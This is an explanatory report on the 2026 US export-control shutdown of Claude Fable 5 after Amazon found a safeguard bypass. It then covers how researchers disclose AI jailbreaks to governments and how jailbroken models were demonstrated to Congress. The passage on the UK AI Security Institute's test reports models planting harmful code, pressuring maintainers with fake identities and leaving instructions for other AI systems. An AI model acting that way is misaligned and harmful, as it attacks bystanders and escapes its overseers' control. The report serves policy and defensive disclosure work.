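Amazon told Anthropic about a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive then told the US government. A day later the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone for nearly three weeks. Most of the evidence published since suggests the bypass was minor, but Anthropic produced much of that evidence, and the government hasn't published its own.

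### From release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

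Amazon's researchers soon found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities when its safeguards should have stopped it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

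Anthropic therefore seems to have heard about the finding first, but the government heard within two days. None of the published accounts mentions an agreed deadline for a fix.

It is less clear whether Amazon volunteered the information. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's only public statement fits either version. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, but what they said isn't public.

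On Friday 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everybody.

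Lutnick apparently intended the models to go offline. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that this would have to happen, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

### What officials asked for, and how Anthropic answered

The next day David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, published the administration's version on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes his account. Anthropic's version comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and from unnamed people close to the company.

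| Account | How serious was the finding? | What did officials ask for? | How did Anthropic respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Serious, because it got past the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's hacking abilities | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model | It refused |
| Anthropic and people close to it | Narrow, and other public models could do the same | Take the models down within 90 minutes | It asked for details and never refused to fix anything |
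| Amazon | No public comment | No public comment | No public comment |

The two sides also disagree about how long Anthropic had. A senior White House official spoke of "begging them for hours", while a person close to Anthropic said it had only 90 minutes. Both accounts of the timing could be roughly right. Axios reports that the call setting the deadline came at 1 p.m., so time ran out at 2:30, but the letter didn't arrive for nearly three more hours.

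Whether Anthropic refused depends partly on what counts as a refusal. Cai and Haslett (2026) reconstructed the calls for Politico in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length in *The Once And Future Fable #2*. Amodei had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a broad jailbreak, and asked for more time and information. He didn't commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon would have taken this as a refusal, even if Amodei thought he was asking for what he needed to fix the problem.

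Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. So by Friday evening, Anthropic was apparently still inferring which finding had caused the shutdown, even though Amazon had already told it about the bypass.

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the customer, a telecoms company, without needing a threat. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

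*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion when the two discussed the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Amazon's finding may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted to make.

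### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign national in the world, which was unprecedented.

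The order relied on a rule that could also apply to a researcher who shows controlled pathogen data to a foreign colleague in Boston. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rule covers use of a hosted model. A customer sends questions and gets answers but never sees the model's parameters or code. The department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

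Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned about this. But the rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and the letter didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

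In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first.

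Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. He also said there had been no interagency review, and that this kind of letter doesn't require one.

A US official likewise told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Neither official's published remarks show what the tests found or whether they were finished before Lutnick sent the letter. The order came about a day after Jassy's call, so any test run in between must have been quick.

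### How dangerous the bypass was

In Anthropic's retest, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the one exploit Fable 5 had produced. Anthropic's business depended on that result. Its first public account of the finding, on 12 June, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and didn't mention any exploit code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June. The first account therefore left out what seems to have worried Amazon most. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these centred on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates how a vulnerability works.

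Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who later criticised Gold Eagle, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and gave her assessment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that nobody had bypassed a guardrail.

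Her description of the tests makes the finding look modest, because the researchers didn't show Fable 5 discovering a serious flaw that nobody knew about. But she goes too far in saying there was no bypass, since Fable 5 had refused a more direct request for similar help and Anthropic itself later called the technique a bypass. Anthropic said Amazon had got only as far as the safety margin.

Officials were annoyed that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Her politics have no bearing on what the report contained, and she sits on a Commerce Department technical committee. But Anthropic chose her, and the government would have found it harder to dismiss an expert both sides had picked.

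Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security professionals signed it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models such as Kimi could do the same. Stamos added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, though Amazon hadn't claimed that anyone could.

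Moussouris notes that her colleagues in the industry hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence that security professionals already used other models for this kind of work, but most of the signatories couldn't judge whether the report contained anything worse.

### The case for the government's action

Officials had little of this evidence when they acted. They had a warning from Amazon, which had real expertise and had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the model went offline. Anthropic had repeatedly said models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. The underlying model could find unknown vulnerabilities and link them into complete attacks, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from ordinary users. If Amazon could get past the safeguards within two days of the release, someone else might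 have got further.

Anthropic's retest doesn't fully answer that worry. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Once And Future Fable #2* points out that a weaker model may spot a flaw in a snippet of code but be unable to search a whole program unaided, which Mythos can do. The retest compared models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Finding out whether the bypass also unlocked Mythos's rarer abilities would have required testing it on much harder tasks.

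Anthropic also relied heavily on the fact that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* replies that an attacker may not need one, because they could use a narrow jailbreak until it stopped working, then switch to another. That is plausible, although each new jailbreak would take effort and give Anthropic's monitoring another chance to detect the attacker.

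There was a fairly good argument for pausing Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI tried the bypass on harder tasks, because a hosted model can come back online but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. That argument is much weaker for the order Lutnick issued, which also took Mythos 5 away from companies using it to fix their software and barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the models the company needed to repair.

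Mowshowitz thought the government's demand was baseless but that Anthropic should have complied while trying to change officials' minds. Complying would have set a precedent that developers pause when the government raises a security concern, and he warned that next time the company might be wrong. A voluntary pause would probably have harmed Anthropic less than the order did. But the government could have made that choice easier by explaining the threat and saying plainly what would happen if Anthropic declined.

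### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first round of talks ended without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the approved list. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use it again from 1 July.

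By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The classifier seems to disprove her first prediction, at least for that technique, but her second looks right because the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic hasn't said how many more, so it's hard to judge whether the fix was worthwhile for a technique the company considered low-risk.

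CAISI's view is known only second-hand. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company do more.

Both statements could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted Amazon's technique blocked more reliably. However, both parties were defending something of their own, Anthropic its product and the official the shutdown. CAISI doesn't appear to have published an assessment that would settle the question.

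### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give selected government agencies access to new models and their safeguards before release if the models significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised that its staff would work alongside the government's testers, and that it would provide computing power for government testing and research and early copies of its reports on how people misuse its models.

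Anthropic also committed to notify the appropriate government officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share the new safeguards so that they can test them. It didn't define "significant" or set a deadline. A serious finding reported only to Anthropic may therefore reach the government too, so a researcher should ask what Anthropic will pass on and whether that includes the researcher's name.

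Anthropic also opened a programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. A new team will monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic will start deploying defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic had little freedom when it made them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, worried the order would make AI companies less open with the government. Anthropic promised more openness, but a company whose problems officials don't yet know about might decide to disclose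 less.

### How the form of the disclosure affected the outcome

The people on the calls had no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal, and thought Amazon's was minor. Sacks described the same finding as a way to operate a cyberweapon. If Anthropic's retest is correct, the bypass would score CJS-0, or informational, on the scale the company has since drafted. Officials could reasonably have doubted such a score from the product's owner, so they would also have needed someone independent to apply the scale.

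Anthropic told US officials on 12 June that other models could do the same thing, but the officials also seem to have had no independent baseline comparison to confirm it. Moussouris says Amazon's researchers also tried their technique on Mythos and on Opus, an older Anthropic model, so their report may have contained part of a comparison, though the published accounts of the calls don't mention it. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. The official was comparing the models' full abilities, but the government needed to know which of those abilities the bypass had unlocked.

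Amazon had reasons both to stay quiet and to speak up, which made its warning harder to interpret. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also develops competing models. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt a rival, and Jassy warned about every company's models. Officials should still check a competitor's report as carefully as they check a developer's denial.

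The warning also went directly to people who could shut the product down. Jassy spoke to the Treasury Secretary, and another cabinet member issued the order a day later. It's unclear whether Jassy expected that. An independent researcher is unlikely to reach the Treasury Secretary, but CAISI and the export-control bureau belong to the same department, so a report to CAISI could lead to a similar order.

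A researcher can lower that risk by putting the request in writing with the evidence. For a finding like Amazon's, the researcher could ask CAISI to run the technique on Fable 5 and two older models within three days, and state that the tests had used only known or planted flaws. Officials could still ignore the request. In Anthropic's case, they had threatened export controls before Amazon called, so a better report might not have prevented the shutdown.

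## What can go wrong when a government holds an unfixed exploit?

An agency that receives an exploit before there is a fix might use it, lose it, keep the finding secret or cause an accident while testing it. Telling the developer at the same time is the best protection, because an exploit is of little use to a spy or a thief once the flaw is fixed. That doesn't work when nobody can fix the flaw, so the researcher should then send the government a description first, and hand over the exploit only when someone there needs it and can explain how they will contain it.

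### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

Intelligence agencies often break into computers through zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether an agency may keep such a flaw for hacking or must disclose it so that the maker can fix it.

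Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps:

1. The agency sends a description of the flaw to the VEP's secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the review board, which include the CIA, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, the board votes.
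4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out.
5. If the board chooses to withhold the flaw, it reconsiders every year. It also has one business day to reconsider if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw.

Even a decision to disclose can therefore take more than two weeks. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaw in one business day.

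Under the VEP's 2017 charter, the board must favour disclosure unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw. But most of the process is policy, not law, so a president can change it. Jason Healey, a former strategist at CISA, told Zero Day that the Trump administration could easily make secrecy the default. Agencies also haven't always followed the rules. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws between 2010 and 2013, and not in the required way.

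The government has published figures for only one year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. The board had withheld ten of them in earlier years. The government doesn't know how many of the 39 were patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

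Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. Readers can't check this against the new figures, which omit the total number reviewed. In 2023, the government would have kept about four flaws if it disclosed 90 percent, or 39 if it disclosed half. The rate is also a poor measure of danger, because one flaw in a widely used operating system can do more harm than dozens in obscure programs.

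### Whether the process covers AI models

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A bug that lets an attacker run code through an AI coding assistant clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak might not, because the charter excludes "misuse of available device features", and typing a cleverly worded request into a chatbot closely resembles such misuse. A capability finding fits the definition even less well. No agency appears to have explained publicly how it applies the process to AI models, so an agency that wanted to keep a jailbreak secret might never have to ask the board.

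Some ordinary flaws also go unreviewed by the board. The charter exempts those that researchers report for rapid disclosure, which is sensible because a review would only delay the fix. Zero Day notes that the board also doesn't review flaws an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. A researcher who asks an agency for confidentiality should therefore avoid any wording that stops the agency from telling the developer.

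An agency would gain most from a way to hijack a popular coding assistant, since that could give it access to the computers of everyone who uses the tool. It would gain much less from a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because governments have their own weapons specialists and can sometimes get models without the usual safeguards. Offensive use is therefore a serious worry for the AI flaws that most resemble software bugs, and these flaws are usually also the easiest to fix.

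*After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that the VEP must change because AI is about to produce a flood of new vulnerabilities. A board that votes on individual flaws would struggle with thousands of them. But a flood could also make each flaw less valuable to keep secret, because someone else would be more likely to find it.

### China's 48-hour rule

In the United States, reporting a flaw to the government is mostly voluntary for researchers and companies. China made reporting compulsory for companies in September 2021. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business there must tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the company and the ministry, and they may not release code that shows how to exploit it.

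The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. CNCERT/CC's partners can see the reports through its database. These partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (China's civilian intelligence service) and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

This is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, but weaker evidence about how often it uses them. In 2022 Microsoft found that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-day flaws and called the 48-hour rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They found that 151 security companies give the Ministry of State Security at least 1,955 flaws a year through a separate database. They think the ministry almost certainly assesses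 these for offensive use, but the figure doesn't measure what the rule added.

Companies have reasons to take the rule seriously. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly reported the Log4Shell flaw. It is unclear whether the ministry acted under the new rule or a contract. According to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, one foreign company that complied received no flaw reports in return, and saw a "significant decrease" in the number of flaws reported to it from China.

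The rule can affect a researcher in Toronto or London whose exploit also works on a Chinese company's product, because warning that company may start the 48-hour clock. The rule covers flaws in network products, so it fits a hijackable AI agent better than a jailbreak. If a flaw would be useful for spying, the researcher could reasonably give the other developers a few days to fix it before telling the Chinese company, though that company's users would stay exposed a little longer. For a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, same-day notice still seems better.

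### Leaks and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Governments have lost exploits they held. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, including one that exploited a Windows flaw. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals across England. A leaked exploit for a hosted AI model would do less damage once the developer had fixed the flaw, but a leak before the fix could be just as bad.

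Security experts raised this danger when the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the act sets security rules for practically all network-enabled products. The draft required companies to tell government agencies about an unpatched flaw within 24 hours of its exploitation. The digital-rights group EFF reports that in October 2023, 56 experts from organisations such as Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab signed an open letter objecting to this requirement.

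R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) describes the risks of requirements that would give dozens of agencies a live database of unfixed flaws. The database would tempt thieves, and nothing would stop the agencies from using the flaws for surveillance. Even a report without technical details could be dangerous, because a skilled person who knows that a flaw exists may be able to rediscover it. Companies might also become less willing to hear from researchers if every report led to a round of notices to government agencies.

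The signatories wanted the duty removed or changed. Their proposed changes would have banned agencies from using reported flaws for intelligence or attacks, and required reports only after a fix was public. They also asked the EU to exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research and to adopt the international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, as the baseline.

The EU doesn't appear to have answered the letter directly. The main argument for early reporting is that some attackers already know about the flaw, so secrecy may hide it more from other potential victims than from attackers. Government response teams can warn hospitals or power companies to disconnect a product even when no patch exists. By the letter's reasoning, though, a report can also reveal the flaw to attackers who don't yet know about it.

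The final law kept the 24-hour deadline for unfixed flaws but covers only those that malicious actors have exploited, which meets the experts' request about good-faith research. It doesn't appear to include the ban on intelligence use. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the company sends its report to one national response team, which passes it to the teams in every other member state where the product is available. ENISA gets the report at the same time, and national regulators receive some of the information.

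A report about a product sold throughout the EU goes to 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it, there would be about a 25 percent chance that at least one did. The real chance may be much lower, but the risk grows with each recipient, which is why the law lets the first team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. HackerOne (2025) wanted companies to be able to delay reports to ENISA as well. Currently, if a company claims exceptional circumstances, ENISA sees only part of the report until the national team releases the rest.

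The duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and ENISA's reporting platform opened the same day. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so independent researchers can't use it.

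By early December, no one had published a count of reports, and no leak was publicly known. Less than three months is too short to settle the dispute, and a spy who copied the database would have no reason to reveal it.

A researcher's own tests don't trigger the reporting duty. But if criminals are already exploiting the same flaw in an AI coding tool, the tool's developer must report it within a day of finding out, regardless of any embargo agreed with the researcher. The Act mostly doesn't cover chatbots that people use only through a website.

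### When the government keeps the result secret

Except for nuclear weapons data, US officials generally can't classify a finding that a researcher made independently, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. But they can classify their own test of it. A government evaluator might reproduce a jailbreak and then be forbidden to confirm publicly that it works, so a legislator would have only the researcher's word for it.

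Outsiders may learn very little, as the US framework for testing models before release shows. Executive Order 14409 made the benchmarking of models' hacking abilities classified. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that the White House previewed the framework for AI companies in August 2026 and that, according to other outlets, the administration didn't plan to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which leaves outsiders with little more than the order's outline.

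Some of this secrecy is justified. If developers knew the exact test tasks, they could train a model to pass them, and detailed results could help attackers choose a model. Neither reason justifies withholding confirmation that a particular flaw was real and that the developer has fixed it. Secrecy can also protect officials from criticism, since outsiders can't judge an order such as the one restricting Fable 5 without seeing the tests behind it.

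The researcher can also lose the freedom to discuss their own work by accepting a government contract or signing a non-disclosure agreement to hear classified results. After a classified briefing, they may struggle to prove that a sentence in their paper came from their own experiments. Before the first meeting, they should save a dated copy of the finding, say that they want to discuss only unclassified information, and ask whether the evaluator will be able to confirm the result publicly.

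### The UK AI Security Institute's testing accident

An evaluator has to run an exploit to check it, and the test can go wrong. On 28 July 2026 the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides users' locations. It had been testing the hacking skills of models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop summarises the account the institute published in August.

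In 10 of 122 runs, two models took a total of 19 malicious actions on the real internet while trying to solve a challenge. They tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainers to accept it. They also left instructions where they expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

The institute stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed test environment. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests, and had the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. It accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but said it hadn't expected anything so severe.

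Private testers make similar mistakes. The next day, a configuration error in a test by the security company Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the internet, where they exploited a real website. Irregular says it has since added safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how outside organisations test its models, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. CyberScoop's report mentions no change at the institute, so a researcher should ask what the institute has changed before sending it an exploit that involves hacking.

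An evaluator who reproduces a hacking jailbreak would create conditions close to those in the institute's test, with a capable model that has its safeguards down and access to attack tools. An offline package with its own practice targets removes the most obvious route to real victims. The evaluator should also agree in advance who will watch the test and what would make them stop it.

When a model gives instructions for making a dangerous biological material, an evaluator should make the material only if there's no other way to answer an important question. An expert can often judge the instructions on paper, and making the material risks an accident. In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention passed on anthrax that it wrongly believed it had killed, potentially exposing dozens of staff.

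### What a researcher can ask for

Four safeguards are within reach of most researchers, but they protect against different things:

| Safeguard | Offensive use | Leaks | Secrecy | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer at the same time | Helps a lot if there is a fix | Shortens the danger if there is a fix | Gives someone else a chance to confirm the finding | Little effect |
| Written embargo with an end date | Depends on the agency's good faith | Little effect | Helps, because silence has a limit | Little effect |
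| Hold back the exploit until requested | Helps until the agency asks for it | Helps, because fewer copies exist | Little effect | Helps, because the two sides can agree on containment first |
| More than one recipient | Makes it harder to keep the flaw quietly | Makes leaks more likely | Helps a lot | Little effect |

The embargo should say that the agency may tell the affected developers at any time, will use the exploit only to test and improve defences, and accepts that the researcher will publish a summary on a stated date. A researcher is unlikely to be able to enforce these terms against an intelligence agency. An evaluator such as CAISI has more reason to keep its word, because it needs people to keep cooperating with it. If an agency won't agree to any end date, the researcher can still describe the exploit without handing it over.

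Holding back the exploit causes delay, and officials may dismiss a claim they can't check. The researcher should therefore include the success rate and the baseline comparison in the first message, and promise to send the full package within a day of a request. When officials request it, the researcher can ask who will open the file and on what kind of system.

A second recipient is useful only if it can act independently. A single instruction from the White House may silence two US agencies. Pairing a government evaluator with CERT/CC is better because CERT/CC can publish a notice itself, though it too depends on federal money. A British and an American evaluator would be more independent of each other, but disclosure would have to comply with export rules. The second recipient doesn't need the exploit, since a summary is enough to show that the first recipient knew about it.

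None of these safeguards can stop an agency from using an exploit during the embargo, retrieve a stolen copy or make officials act on a warning. A researcher who finds a way to hijack a popular coding assistant can avoid most of the danger by giving the exploit to the developer and only a summary to the government until the fix is out. If an open-weight model gives real help with a biological weapon, there's no fix to wait for, and an evaluator can't judge the threat without seeing at least some of the evidence. Sharing it is then usually worth the risk, but with one named team instead of a whole department.

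## What do live demonstrations do for legislators?

Live demonstrations seem good at getting legislators' attention, but there is little sign yet that they lead to laws. Legislators can't patch a model and rarely need the exploit itself. To write a rule, they need to know how common a weakness is, how much it helps an attacker, and what would reduce the danger. Most demonstrations in Washington have left at least one of these unclear.

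### How a legislator differs from an evaluator

A government evaluator has staff who can rerun a jailbreak and judge the result, but a congressional office may have one person who covers technology along with several other subjects. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now gets much of its technical advice from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency.

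Legislators are also hard to hold to an embargo. The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution stops anyone from suing or prosecuting members of Congress over what they say in legislative proceedings, so a senator could read a jailbreak prompt aloud at a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its public record, and the Supreme Court later held that the clause protected him.

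Classified briefings have stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that both companies used such briefings in April 2026 to tell House Homeland Security Committee staff about their new models' hacking abilities. An independent researcher can't classify a finding, so it is safest to assume that anything on the screen may become public.

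A one-page summary gives legislators most of what they need to write a rule. If they want to see the exploit work, the researcher can demonstrate it without giving them a copy.

### NCITE's demonstrations at the House

The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) is a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, funded by the Department of Homeland Security. On 22 April 2026 it held a closed session with the House Homeland Security Committee. NCITE brought "abliterated" models, which have had their refusal mechanism disabled. Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* describes students and members of Congress asking the models about attacks and explosives.

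The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress, and he told reporters afterwards that it answered in under three seconds (Nickel, 2026, *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*). The presenters concealed the names of the models, some of which were American and some foreign. Although the session was closed, several members went straight to the press with what they had seen.

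The committee held an all-day exhibition on 1 September, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, and NCITE (2026) was the only academic partner. Members, their staff and other federal employees moved between seven laptops and saw how the models could help terrorists radicalise people, choose targets and produce propaganda. One congressional staffer got a step-by-step attack plan from a model, which answered yes when the staffer asked whether to carry it out.

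NCITE says that no abliterated models existed in 2023 and that more than 5,000 exist now. People can download these open-weight models for free and run them on their own computers, where neither a company nor the police can see what they ask.

### Other demonstrations in Washington

On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI legislation, organised an exhibition in a House office building with research groups from 14 universities. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staffers tried tools that designed new viruses and faked people's voices, according to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025).

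One exhibitor, an MIT AI safety group called MAIA, had built a system that could flood businesses, government offices or emergency lines with convincing automated calls. Its members played recordings of calls to businesses that had volunteered. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*, a public web page, lists the commercial services the system uses. Legislators didn't need that detail, and it could save an imitator some time.

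Anthropic gave its demonstration in public. The House Oversight Committee's *Chair Mace Announces Bipartisan Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited the press to a livestreamed session with three AI companies on 22 July 2025. The details of Anthropic's part are less certain than the date because they come from Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary that gets the chair's name wrong.

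By that account, Kevin Troy of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team played a sped-up video of an AI model attacking a replica of the network of Equifax, a credit agency that hackers broke into in 2017. The attack took well under an hour and cost about ten cents in model use. Troy told members that Claude couldn't do this "out of the box". It needed a special toolkit, which he said the public couldn't easily use. In May 2026 Anthropic also showed Mythos Preview live to the Homeland Security Committee, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026).

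CivAI, a non-profit founded by the software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, prefers small private meetings. By early January 2026 it had given about two dozen demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. Its app got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like instructions for making dangerous pathogens. CivAI doesn't release the app and keeps its biological examples private to avoid inspiring anyone.

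### Two episodes from 2023

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box into a White House briefing on AI and biological weapons. It held a dozen test tubes containing the ingredients for a possible pandemic, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped design the demonstration, had asked ChatGPT how to assemble a deadly pathogen and put the unassembled pieces into the tubes, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

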